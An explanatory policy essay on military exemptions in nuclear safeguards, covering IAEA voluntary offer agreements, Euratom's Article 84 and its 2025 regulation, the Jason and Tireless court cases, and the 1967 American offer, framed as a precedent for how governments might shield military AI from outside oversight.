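# Military exemptions in nuclear safeguards and what they suggest for oversight of frontier AI

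## Nuclear safeguards and the states that need not accept them

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, measurement, surveillance and inspection that outside bodies use to check what happens to a state's nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation, applies them worldwide. Most countries must open all their peaceful nuclear work to its inspectors, but the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) need not. All five have nonetheless let the IAEA into some of their civilian plants, on terms that keep their weapons work closed. Those terms are relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because a great power might admit inspectors to its commercial laboratories and data centres but not to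 its military ones.

Europe has a second nuclear inspectorate under the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which six states founded by a treaty signed in Rome in March 1957. The treaty came into force on 1 January 1958, a few months after the IAEA's Statute. Euratom's inspectors, who now work for the European Commission, get their powers from the treaty. According to the *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022), Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts material from the use its holder declared. In most countries, the IAEA looks instead for diversion to nuclear weapons. Declaring a military use would not by itself cause a Euratom member to fail Euratom's test, and Article 84 in any case excludes material in defence processing from inspection. In EU countries without nuclear weapons, both sets of inspectors visit the same plants.

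### What the inspectors count

Safeguards track fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction, because every nuclear weapon needs some and making it takes specialised industrial facilities. Natural uranium is unsuitable for a weapon because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with its own atomic mass) that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. The IAEA classes uranium with at least 20% uranium-235 as highly enriched and treats it as usable in a weapon without further enrichment. Plutonium barely exists in nature, but it forms in reactor fuel when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a reprocessing plant can then separate it from the spent fuel.

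Safeguards are difficult because civilian industry also uses the materials and plants that can be used to make nuclear weapons. Enrichment plants make fuel for power stations, and some reactors burn plutonium mixed with uranium. Plutonium in a factory is therefore not in itself evidence of wrongdoing, and inspectors have to establish how much there should be and whether it is all still there.

The IAEA uses a threshold called the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The threshold is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of contained uranium-235 for low enriched uranium. For natural uranium, it is 10 tonnes of total uranium. These amounts allow for losses during manufacturing, so they differ from critical masses, the smallest amounts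 that will sustain a chain reaction.

Safeguards have to account for how quickly material could be used in a weapon, as well as how much of it there is. The IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into finished weapon components in 7 to 10 days, and pure plutonium oxide in one to three weeks. Plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months, and low enriched uranium three to twelve. These estimates assume that the state has already built its conversion plants, rehearsed the process and finished the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, which is a pessimistic assumption for most countries. Because the times differ so much, inspectors need to visit some stores far more often than others. If they checked plutonium metal only once a year, a state could have made it into weapon components many months before the next visit.

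Nuclear safeguards aim to detect a diversion of nuclear material early enough for other governments to react, and to deter diversion by making early detection likely. They do not physically prevent a state from taking its own material.

### How the balance closes

Each state is responsible for accounting for its nuclear material. Operators divide their plants into "material balance areas", where they can measure all the material that enters, leaves or remains. They keep a ledger for each area, take a physical inventory periodically, and report the results to the IAEA through a national or regional authority. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the model text for these arrangements, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in 1971. Under paragraph 7 of that text, the IAEA verifies the state's findings and must take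 some measurements of its own to do so.

Independent measurements matter because a dishonest operator can make false books agree in several ways. The operator could understate what arrived, overstate what was thrown away, replace real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrow material from another site during an inspection. So inspectors compare the ledger with the shipping papers, count and weigh items, measure the radiation from containers, and send samples to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria.

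Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container but does not prevent it, and newer electronic seals log each opening. If the seal is intact and the camera footage shows no movement, the inspector can rely on the last measurement instead of taking a new one. A broken seal does not prove theft, since people also break seals by accident and in emergencies, but inspectors then have to measure the material again.

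All of this feeds one equation. Add receipts to the opening stock, subtract shipments, and the result is what the books say should be there. Subtract the closing stock that people actually measured, and whatever remains is the "material unaccounted for". Here is an invented year at a small reprocessing plant:

| | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, measured | 40 |
| Receipts | + 300 |
| Shipments | − 290 |
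| Stock according to the books | 50 |
| Closing stock, measured | 47 |
| Unexplained difference | 3 |

Three kilograms is well short of the 8 kg that counts as a significant quantity. It is also about the gap that measurement error would produce if no plutonium had been diverted, because plutonium in solution sticks to pipes and filters and no instrument measures it exactly. The IAEA expects an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance, a value it set in the 1970s from operating experience. For the 300 kg that came in, 1% is 3 kg, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, in about a third of all years. Chance would produce a gap of 8 kg or more in fewer than one year in a hundred, so inspectors would want an explanation for one.

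Accountancy becomes less able to detect missing material as plants grow. At 800 kg a year, the same 1% error comes to 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. At 8 tonnes a year, it would be ten. This is one reason for adding seals and cameras, and for having operators of large plants update their figures almost continuously so that inspectors can draw up balances more than once a year. Someone who stole a kilogram a month would never leave a large gap in any single month, so the IAEA also adds up the unexplained differences over successive periods.

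Most reactors are easier to check because their fuel comes in separate, numbered assemblies. Inspectors can count these, and the unexplained difference between the records and the count should be zero.

The model text protects the inspected state too. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and it must guard commercial and industrial secrets. If a state considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the state's premises and leave them there. The state must consent to each inspector, although the Board may take up the matter if repeated refusals get in the way of inspections. Countries without nuclear weapons won these terms to protect their civilian industries, and countries with weapons wanted more protection because they also had military secrets to keep.

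### Two classes of state

The NPT, which took effect in March 1970, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only five members qualify. All other members give up nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them, but not the five, to accept IAEA safeguards on all source and special fissionable material (broadly, uranium, thorium and plutonium) in all their peaceful nuclear activities.

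The exemption has some logic, whether or not it is fair. Safeguards under Article III verify a state's promise not to turn peaceful nuclear material into weapons, and the five nuclear-weapon states made no such promise. An inspector who traced plutonium from an American power station into an American warhead would not, by that alone, have found a breach of the NPT. The five did promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. Any member, including the five, may supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons only if safeguards apply to the material there. But this rule requires inspections only in the recipient's plants, not the supplier's.

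People often overlook that even states without nuclear weapons have a military exemption, although their safeguards agreement is the strictest of the standard ones. The NPT forbids them nuclear explosives but leaves other military uses open, and the standard example is submarine propulsion. Under paragraph 14 of the model text, a state may take material out of safeguards for such a use. It must first tell the IAEA, and make clear that the material will not go into weapons and that no earlier promise of peaceful use covers it. The state and the IAEA then agree on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply, and the state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards. The IAEA agrees only to these procedural matters, and does not approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it. Safeguards resume when the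 material returns to peaceful use.

### Three kinds of agreement

Article III requires a state without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The agreement gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. This includes material the state should have declared but did not.

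Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has instead signed a voluntary offer agreement. The state offers a list of civilian facilities, or of material in them, and the IAEA selects where to apply safeguards. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, says in *Voluntary Offer Agreement* that the motive was commercial, because states without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against uninspected rivals. President Johnson had made his 1967 offer to address this complaint.

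An Additional Protocol supplements either kind of safeguards agreement. It gives the IAEA more information, for instance on uranium mines, fuel-cycle research and exports of nuclear equipment. In most states it also gives the agency access to more places at short notice. States with comprehensive agreements may decline to sign one, but those that sign must accept the whole model text. Nuclear-weapon states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, can choose which measures to accept.

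The protocol was created because accounting for all the nuclear material at declared plants cannot reveal an undeclared one. Iraq belonged to the NPT and had declared facilities under inspection, but it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, Iraq exploited the IAEA's practice of inspecting only what states had declared. The IAEA approved the model protocol in 1997. Where a state has both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities.

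The IAEA draws no such conclusion about a nuclear-weapon state, and could not. Under a comprehensive agreement, it aims to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Under a voluntary offer agreement, it aims only to detect unauthorized withdrawals of material from selected facilities. For 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA found that material under safeguards in selected facilities in the five states had stayed in peaceful activities or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". A state that withdrew material under the rules would therefore receive the same finding as a state that withdrew none.

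### Four questions for every arrangement

Two agreements can share a name and most of their wording and still give inspectors very different powers. Four questions bring out the differences.

- Who draws up the list of what is open to inspection? A comprehensive agreement leaves the state little choice, because the duty covers everything peaceful. A voluntary offer begins with the state's own decision, which may take in nearly all its civilian plants or only a few.

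- Who selects from the list? Under the voluntary offers the IAEA does, and a place on the list is no guarantee that an inspector will ever visit. A state can therefore make a broad offer and still see few inspections.

- What may the state withdraw, and on what grounds? A state without nuclear weapons can take material out only in defined circumstances, such as the military use under paragraph 14. Britain, as ONR notes, may withdraw material or remove entire facilities from its agreement for reasons of national security.

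- What exactly do the inspectors verify? It might be that no material has gone into weapons, that a user has kept to the use he declared, or merely that nothing has left a chosen building outside the agreed procedure. The same seals and instruments can serve all three purposes, so a count of inspections or cameras will not reveal which assurance a state has actually given.

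## The Euratom Treaty's exclusion of defence material

Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty ends safeguards once fissile material enters special processing for defence. As written, the exclusion covers little beyond material in a weapons plant or a military store. The European Commission's regulations later widened it to exempt whatever a member with nuclear weapons assigns to defence, and in 2005 the European Court of Justice ruled that no part of the treaty applies to military uses of nuclear energy. The exclusion exists because France refused to join a Euratom that could inspect its bomb programme.

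### French terms and German objections

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany negotiated the treaty between 1955 and 1957, and only France meant to build nuclear weapons. Deschamps writes in *Euratom and France's military plans* that the heads of the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) at first disliked the project because they expected to have to share their scientific lead. Pierre Guillaumat, who ran the CEA, thought the military programme should come first. Some of the high command opposed any supranational atomic body.

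The CEA came to support Euratom because it needed enriched uranium and money. The United States would sell uranium-235 only in small quantities, at a high price and too weakly enriched for weapons, and it was reluctant to take French plutonium in exchange. Pooled European funds might pay for power stations and an enrichment plant. If six countries shared the cost of the civilian programme, France could spend more of its own money on the military one. French leaders were therefore willing to accept Euratom, provided that it could not supervise their weapons research.

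In the Paris accords of October 1954, West Germany had given up the right to make nuclear weapons, and it objected to a treaty that would treat members unequally. It also worried that France could plead military secrecy to escape the supervision and data exchanges that bound everyone else, while its partners indirectly helped French military research. The other four neither wanted nor could afford a bomb and also favoured a ban, according to CVCE's *Euratom* (2012), a short history from a Luxembourg archive on European integration. The Americans liked the idea of a peaceful European nuclear community and did not support the French military programme.

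Paul-Henri Spaak, the Belgian foreign minister who chaired the negotiating committee, proposed a moratorium of several years on making nuclear weapons as a compromise. Deschamps dates the proposal to May 1955, but that is too early, because the committee grew out of the Messina conference of early June 1955. The first half of 1956 is much more likely. France read the moratorium very narrowly. A pause in production does little to delay a country that has not finished its research, as long as the research can continue.

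French leaders repeatedly told their partners that the National Assembly would never ratify a treaty that barred France from building the bomb. The threat was credible because the Assembly had blocked the treaty for a European army in August 1954. When deputies debated Euratom in July 1956, Guy Mollet's government assured them that the treaty would leave France free to develop nuclear weapons, and they voted for the negotiations to continue. The Suez crisis that autumn, in which American pressure helped force Britain and France out of Egypt, convinced the French government that it needed the bomb as soon as possible. By then, France would promise to use nuclear energy only for civilian purposes if the whole world disarmed, and not otherwise.

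In January 1957 the German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, gave way to France. He was determined to get the Common Market, which the six governments were negotiating alongside Euratom, and he could not have it without France. Deschamps describes the concession as exempting facilities involved in a member's national defence from supervision. The six signed both treaties in Rome that March, and France tested its first nuclear device in February 1960.

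In a parallel dispute, France wanted Euratom to own all fissile material and have a monopoly on supplying it, so it did not object to strong controls in general. CVCE's *Euratom’s monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* gives its main motives as securing enough cheap material for French plants and restraining any independent German atomic industry. In December 1956 France also asked for ten years of preferential supply. West Germany resisted, and in February 1957 the six negotiating states agreed that Euratom would own only special fissile materials.

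Skogmar's *The United States, Euratom and European Integration 1955-1957* describes the result as a compromise between American, French and German positions that the parties later carried out only in part. It argues that, in the long run, Euratom did less to integrate an industry than to guarantee that West Germany remained without nuclear weapons. If this is right, the defence exclusion did little to weaken Euratom's main function, because West Germany's nuclear industry remained under inspection.

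### What Article 77 checks

The safeguards chapter in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) runs from Article 77 to Article 85. Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that ores, source materials (chiefly natural and depleted uranium, and thorium) and special fissile materials are not diverted from the uses their users have declared. The Commission must also satisfy itself that users comply with the treaty's supply rules and with any safeguards commitments Euratom has made to outside countries and organisations.

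The test is only whether the user declared the material's purpose truthfully. If a company declares that a tonne of uranium is for power-station fuel and then ships it to a weapons laboratory, that counts as diversion. The same shipment would not be diversion if the company had named the laboratory in its declaration. Article 2 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community*, which lists Euratom's tasks, is just as neutral between civil and military uses. It provides for supervision to keep nuclear materials from purposes "other than those for which they are intended".

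Euratom's cooperation agreements with supplier countries, which concern the peaceful use of nuclear energy, can nevertheless rule out military use. If uranium reaches France under an agreement that limits it to peaceful purposes, the Commission must enforce that limit there as it would anywhere else. A French user could not remove the limit by declaring a military purpose for the uranium.

The Commission today describes its duty more narrowly than the treaty does. When the European Commission (2025) announced its latest safeguards rules, it wrote that Article 77 "explicitly requires" it to prevent the diversion of "civil nuclear materials", but the word "civil" does not appear in Article 77. In its 2023 proposal for those rules, the Commission supported the wording with a footnote quoting Article 84, so it was applying a limit from Article 84 to Article 77.

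Where the safeguards do apply, the Commission's powers are stronger than the IAEA's. A state has to consent to each IAEA inspector, but the Commission need only consult a member state once, before an inspector's first assignment there. After that, inspectors have access "at all times" to all places, data and people dealing with safeguarded material, as far as their task requires. Government escorts may accompany them but may not delay them. If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice to order it, and the President must decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission may order the inspection itself and seek approval afterwards.

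The Commission can also punish a company that breaks the rules. The penalties, from lightest to heaviest, are a warning, the loss of financial or technical help, up to four months under an outside administrator, and the removal of some or all of the company's nuclear material. Without a limit in the treaty, an inspector backed by powers like these could trace plutonium into a bomb factory.

### Where Article 84 draws the line

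Article 84 first forbids discrimination "on grounds of the use" for which material is intended, then confines the inspectors' powers to the aims of the safeguards chapter. Its last provision excludes materials "intended to meet defence requirements" from safeguards while they are "being specially processed for this purpose", or once they have been so processed and are in a military establishment under an operational plan.

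Material intended for defence therefore remains open to inspection until its special processing begins. After processing, the exclusion depends on where the material is, so on this wording finished weapons material in a civilian warehouse would be open to inspectors again. The exclusion covers materials, whereas Adenauer's concession, as Deschamps reports it, covered facilities. An inspector might have to leave the defence material in a building alone but still have the right to count the civilian material next to it.

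Under this reading, the ban on discrimination means that uranium for bombs gets the same inspection as uranium for power stations until special processing begins. The Germans could count that as a gain, since French military secrecy would protect the weapons plant but not the mine and mill that supplied it.

The safeguards chapter, however, does not define special processing or oblige a government to announce when it starts. If a plant enriches uranium for both power stations and the navy, using the same machines in the same way, it is debatable whether the navy's order is "specially processed", and the party best placed to know also wants inspectors kept out. Tightening the procedures would also be difficult. Article 85 requires a unanimous Council to adapt them, so France could block any change.

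### The regulation in force

The Commission sets the detailed rules by regulation. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) replaced the twenty-year-old Regulation 302/2005 on 6 July 2025, although some of the old reporting annexes stay in use until October 2028. The reasons for the change were largely unrelated to defence. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), technology and the nuclear industry had changed, and the Commission wanted electronic reporting, earlier attention to safeguards in the design of new plants, and lighter duties for people who hold very little material.

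Article 39 of the new regulation covers the "nuclear-weapon Member State", defined as France, and sorts French plants and materials by how firmly France has committed them to defence.

- The regulation does not apply at all to installations, parts of installations or materials that France has *assigned* to defence requirements.

- For those that are only *liable to be assigned*, the Commission and France agree how far the regulation applies and by what procedures. These must leave inspectors able to apply safeguards to civil material, and must now cover the decommissioning of such plants. The two sides may also agree, case by case, that inspectors will see specific records in place of shipping documents.

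- Some plants handle material liable to be assigned at certain times and civil material at others. Their operators must declare the plant's basic technical characteristics, and the Commission can set site-specific safeguards rules.

- Other plants handle civil and defence material at the same time. The same duties apply, but with exceptions for national security where access to the plant could be restricted on that ground.

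The accounting rules cover all civil material at both kinds of mixed plant. But France is exempt from some duties, such as supplying a general description of each site, that exist mainly to carry out the IAEA's Additional Protocol in the other member states.

A plant that handles both civil and defence material is hard to inspect even when the operator is honest. Suppose inspectors check the accounts for 100 kg of civil plutonium and find 3 kg missing, and the operator explains that it went into the defence line by mistake. The regulation gives the inspectors no right to see the defence records, so they cannot confirm the explanation by checking for an extra 3 kg there. They can reject the explanation and report a loss, or rely on whatever special procedure the Commission and France have agreed. In an entirely civil plant, they would measure the material in the rest of the building.

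The word "assigned" makes the exemption start earlier than it does under Article 84, because a government can assign ore to defence long before anyone processes it specially for a weapon. The regulation leaves the assignment to France and, at least in Article 39, does not require the Commission's consent.

### From mine to warhead

To illustrate the difference, suppose a French company mines ten tonnes of natural uranium for the weapons programme. (France no longer mines uranium or produces new weapons material.) The ten tonnes contain about 70 kg of uranium-235.

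| Stage | On the words of Article 84 | Under the 2025 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Ore meant for weapons | Open to inspection | Exempt once France assigns it to defence |
| Conversion and low enrichment in a plant that also supplies power stations | Open, unless this already counts as special processing | Exempt if assigned; if only liable to be assigned, as France and the Commission agree |
| Enrichment to weapons grade | Closed | Exempt |
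| Casting and machining of metal parts | Closed | Exempt |
| Warhead at a military base | Closed | Exempt |
| Uranium from a dismantled warhead, diluted for power-station fuel | Open again | Applies again once the material is civil |

The treaty's wording would end inspection somewhere in the enrichment plant, but the regulation allows it to end as early as the mine. Inspectors' right of access comes from the treaty, not the regulation, so they might still claim a right to look at ore assigned to defence. But the regulation requires operators to keep records and send in reports, and without those an inspector has nothing to compare the ore with.

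France has a good reason to want the earlier line, because a state that wants to keep the size of its stockpile secret has to hide what goes into the process as well as what comes out. If inspectors watched all ten tonnes enter the enrichment plant and later measured the depleted uranium left over, they would find about 9,955 kg with 0.3% uranium-235. That contains 30 kg of uranium-235, so they would know that the other 40 kg had gone into the weapons programme, enough for about 45 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. They would have worked out the output of a military plant without entering its closed section.

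### Why only France and Britain came to need it

Article 84 names no country, so in 1957 it exempted whatever defence material any of the six founding members might come to have, even if only France had plans for any. The NPT changed this in practice. West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries ratified it in 1975, and their joint safeguards agreement with Euratom and the IAEA took effect in February 1977. The European Commission now lists 26 member states under that agreement, every EU country except France.

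Euratom members other than France are not allowed to make nuclear explosives, so they have no weapons material to exclude. They could in theory take uranium out of IAEA safeguards for submarine fuel, but none of them operates nuclear submarines. If one did, it could invoke Article 84 of the treaty but not the exemptions in Article 39 of the regulation, which apply only in France.

Britain already had nuclear weapons when it joined Euratom in 1973. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2005/302* names Britain and France as the countries whose defence plants and materials the old regulation left out. West Germany had wanted the treaty to apply equally to all members, and on paper it still does, but since Brexit the defence exclusion has in practice applied only to France.

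### The Jason reactor

The biggest legal dispute about the military boundary concerned a small reactor and arose outside the treaty's safeguards chapter. The British Ministry of Defence ran the 10 kW reactor, called Jason, at the Royal Naval College in Greenwich, London, from 1962 to 1996. The navy used it to train staff and to support research on submarine propulsion. When the ministry decommissioned it, the Commission asked for general data on the plan for disposing of the radioactive waste.

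The Commission relied on Article 37, in the treaty's chapter on health and safety. This article requires a member state to give the Commission general data on any plan to dispose of radioactive waste, so that it can judge whether the disposal might contaminate another member's water, soil or airspace. Britain refused to supply the data, arguing that the treaty did not cover military reactors.

An English court had already taken Britain's side in a related case. Two objectors had challenged waste permits for the atomic weapons sites at Aldermaston and Burghfield. They relied on a Euratom directive that requires authorities to justify in advance any activity that exposes people to radiation. Estates Gazette's *R (on the application of Marchiori and another) v Environment Agency* summarises the judgment, in which the court held that the treaty regulates only civilian uses. The judge found it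 striking that neither the recitals nor the list of Euratom's tasks mentions nuclear weapons, which a few powers already had in 1957. He also relied on Ruling 1/78, a 1978 European Court decision, as evidence that Euratom's real concern was a nuclear common market.

Ruling 1/78 gives this conclusion only modest support. It dealt with Euratom's part in a planned convention on the physical protection of nuclear material. Hansard (1978) records a minister describing the convention as one on materials, facilities and transports "for peaceful purposes". In such a case, a court can say that Euratom is about a common market without deciding what the treaty means for a naval reactor. The Commission rejected the Marchiori judgment. According to Hansard (2001), the British government replied that it noted the Commission's views and repeated that the treaty did not apply to military activities.

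In October 2003 the Commission also took Britain to court over waste from refitting and refuelling nuclear submarines at Devonport, as Agence Europe's *Commission refers United Kingdom to Court of Justice* (2003) reported. The first judgment came in the Jason case, C-61/03. The Commission argued that protecting the public from radiation is a single aim that cannot be split by source, since contamination from a naval reactor does the same harm as contamination from a civil one. Britain, supported by France, answered that the treaty covered only civil uses.

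Before the judges ruled, Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed gave them an independent opinion. Nuclear Engineering International reported that he thought the waste rules covered military reactors, but that a state could withhold data if disclosure would harm "the essential interests of national security". He did not think a training reactor in Greenwich raised such interests, and he concluded that Britain was in breach both for withholding the information and for refusing to negotiate. Under his approach, a government would have to justify its secrecy case by case.

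The Court usually follows such opinions, but on 12 April 2005 its Grand Chamber, sitting with thirteen judges, did not. It dismissed the application and ordered the Commission to pay the costs, according to the operative part published in Times Higher Education's *Commission's case against UK* (2005).

According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, the Court noted that the Euratom Treaty's preamble refers to peace, prosperity and the peaceful development of atomic energy. It gave more weight to a comparison with the treaty for the European Economic Community (EEC), which the same six states signed on the same day. The EEC treaty contains clauses to protect members' defence interests. Under one of these, Article 223, a state need not supply information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Euratom Treaty has no equivalent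 clauses. Britain and France had argued that states would never have given up such protection by mere implication in a field as sensitive as nuclear weapons. The Court concluded from the missing clauses that military activities lie outside the Euratom Treaty.

The consequences became clear a year later, in a case about the submarine HMS Tireless. It had put into Gibraltar in May 2000 with a leak in its reactor's cooling circuit and stayed a year for repairs. The Commission complained that Britain had not told local people in advance what to do in a radiation emergency, as a Euratom directive required. Geelhoed again looked for a way to apply the rules. Verdú Baeza (2006), in *TJCE*, explains that Geelhoed considered separating such advice from waste data, which might let an outsider work out the design of a military reactor. Britain could have met its duty by posting people a copy of Gibraltar's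 public safety plan, which probably would not have revealed any military secrets.

Geelhoed nevertheless advised the Court to reject the complaint, because he thought the Jason judgment ruled out such distinctions. Agence Europe's *Advocate General Geelhoed regrets people were not informed about nuclear submarine* (2005) reported his dissatisfaction with that result. In March 2006 the Court agreed with his legal conclusion. It held that military use falls outside all the treaty's provisions, and that a directive cannot apply more broadly than the treaty article it is based on.

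In both judgments, the court accepted that protecting health from military nuclear activity is vitally important and said that the EU's general treaty might instead supply a legal basis for new measures. Nuclear Engineering International noted that the Commission would have needed the support of the Council, where the member governments sit, to get the Jason data. Geelhoed identified one smaller exception. Member states must still report overall radioactivity in their air, water and soil, and those totals will include whatever military sites have released.

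### What is left for Article 84 to do

If every military use lies outside the treaty, it is hard to see why the treaty needed to exclude defence material from one chapter. A single line could have excluded the whole field, as the EU AI Act later did for military systems. Instead, the treaty has a detailed rule about special processing and operational plans, placed among the safeguards. That would normally suggest that the other chapters, including the one on health, have no such exclusion. The Court, however, took the lack of an explicit exclusion in those chapters to mean that they do not cover military uses either.

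The Court's defenders can reply that it was looking for a particular kind of clause. According to Verdú Baeza's account of the judgment, which is more exact on this point than InforMEA's summary, the judges found that the Euratom Treaty lacked rules under which states may invoke and protect their essential defence interests. Article 223 of the EEC Treaty is such a rule because a government can rely on it when a problem arises, whereas Article 84 of the Euratom Treaty only exempts certain material from inspection. The Court therefore did not contradict the text outright, but its picture of a treaty that never provides for defence still seems exaggerated, because the treaty also has a secrecy system for research information whose disclosure could harm members' defence interests.

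On a better defence of the judgment, Article 84 states when nuclear material becomes military, which is when special processing begins, and does not remove anything from the treaty's scope. Uranium can start as civil material and become military later, so even a purely civilian treaty would need a rule for when an inspector with access to "all places" should stop following it.

That makes the Jason judgment and Article 84 compatible, but it creates other problems. If material becomes military only when special processing begins, ore that France has assigned to defence but not yet processed is still covered by the treaty, and the Commission's regulation exempts too much. If assignment alone makes the ore military, the regulation is sound, but the words about special processing have almost no effect. The ban on discrimination by use also becomes narrower, because it would then apply only between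 civilian uses, such as research and electricity, which is a much less serious matter than the one West Germany had complained about.

The negotiating history does not settle the matter. France spent two years fighting to keep its weapons programme out of Euratom, which suggests that the governments did not assume the treaty would be purely civilian. But that fight also makes it very unlikely that France knowingly accepted European control over military reactors through the health chapter. Worried negotiators sometimes write down a protection they think they already have. The Court's conclusion is probably closer to what France thought it was signing, but Geelhoed's approach fits the treaty's text better.

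His approach would also have been workable. Britain could have sent the Commission an outline of the waste plan for a retired training reactor and withheld anything that revealed how submarine reactors work. Verdú Baeza calls the outcome of the two cases an apparent absurdity because people near a damaged naval reactor lack the European right to information that they would have near a civil one. He adds that the outcome fits the Court's general reluctance in those years to apply European law to national defence.

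The judgments changed little in the daily practice of safeguards, because the regulation of February 2005 had exempted defence-assigned material two months before the Court ruled on Jason. But they made that exemption much harder to challenge. If the Commission now tried to return to the line drawn in Article 84 and inspect ore that France had assigned to weapons but not yet processed, France could cite the Tireless judgment and refuse.

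## The American offer of 1967 and the agreement that followed

France bargained hard to keep European inspectors away from its weapons programme, but the United States invited IAEA inspection even though no treaty required it. President Lyndon Johnson made the offer in December 1967 because a complaint about trade was holding up the NPT negotiations. This origin explains many of the features that seem odd in the resulting agreement.

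### The complaint from Japan and Europe

Arms Control Wonk's *LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (2013) reports that nobody seriously proposed inspecting nuclear-armed states in the IAEA's early years. Many supporters of the planned treaty wanted above all to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and inspecting an American power station would do little to help.

In 1967 Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected to a draft treaty that imposed inspections only on states without such weapons. They worried that inspections would burden their companies but not American ones. According to the State Department history in the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, they feared that inspections might interfere with running a plant efficiently, and that inspectors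 with access to its buildings and records might learn its trade secrets. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, from DTIRP, a Pentagon programme that deals with treaty inspections, also mentions concern about the expense.

Negotiators tried and failed to write safeguards for the nuclear-weapon states into the treaty. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to winning over the major industrial countries. On 2 December Johnson said that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it would refuse itself. He said that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all its nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain announced a similar offer on 4 December.

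Johnson gave up very little, because the offer did not cover the weapons programme and would take effect only when other countries had accepted inspection. But the offer addressed the complaint, and West Germany and Japan both said publicly that the two offers were important.

Inspections of American companies then took years to begin. Safeguards under the NPT took effect in West Germany and its Euratom partners in February 1977. The United States signed its agreement that November, the Senate approved it in July 1980, and it came into force on 9 December 1980. The Europeans therefore faced the disadvantage they had complained about for nearly four years.

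### A doubled budget

The IAEA's Board set up a committee in 1970 to advise on safeguards agreements under the NPT, and nearly fifty governments took part. Cost was one of the committee's hardest problems. The United States and Britain together had as many eligible plants as all the states without nuclear weapons. To inspect them all, the IAEA would have had to double its safeguards budget and spend the increase on two countries that were free to make nuclear weapons anyway.

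Australia proposed a cheaper way to meet the purpose of the offers. The IAEA would carry out full inspections only at American and British plants that were of advanced design or sensitive in international competition, and could do less at the others. Japan, West Germany and Italy endorsed the idea. Their support is good evidence that the complaint was about commerce, because a government worried about secret diversion would not choose which plants to inspect by their commercial importance. Inspecting an ageing research reactor at an American university, for example, would not have helped Mitsubishi or Siemens, because the reactor did not compete with them for orders.

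The preamble to the American agreement reflects the bargain. The agreement's stated aim is to show other states that safeguards would not put them at a commercial disadvantage, and the preamble limits the IAEA's spending to what that aim requires. When the Board approved the text in September 1976, the IAEA's Director General told it that his staff would use the Australian criteria to choose plants.

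The agreement's limits on routine inspection, which are the same as those in the standard agreement for other states, give an idea of the costs. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days a year. A plant that makes low-enriched fuel can receive at most 100 days, plus 0.4 days for each "effective kilogram" it handles. Effective kilograms are the uranium's weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so richer material counts for more. A plant that processes 500 tonnes a year at 4% enrichment handles 500,000 × 0.04², or 800 effective kilograms, and could receive up to 420 inspector-days.

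The cost problem has not gone away. After President Clinton proposed a treaty in 1993 to end the production of fissile material for weapons, the IAEA estimated internally that safeguarding all civilian nuclear activities in the nuclear-weapon states would cost more than twice its annual safeguards budget, according to Arms Control Wonk. In 1996 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that covering about 875 locations in the five states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 inspector-days a year, when the IAEA needed 8,200 for everything it was then doing. The fuel plant in the example above could have taken up a twentieth of that.

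### Who lists and who selects

Article 1 of the agreement repeats Johnson's exclusion and requires the United States to give the IAEA a list of facilities "not associated with activities with direct national security significance". The United States may add facilities to the list or remove them "as it deems appropriate". The agreement defines many terms, including "batch", but does not define "direct national security significance".

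In theory, the IAEA could contest the omission of a civilian plant from the list, since Article 21 sends most disputes about the agreement's interpretation to a tribunal of three arbitrators. A challenge would probably be futile, because Article 34 lets the United States remove any facility at any time without giving a reason. According to the State Department history, the United States has sole authority over eligibility.

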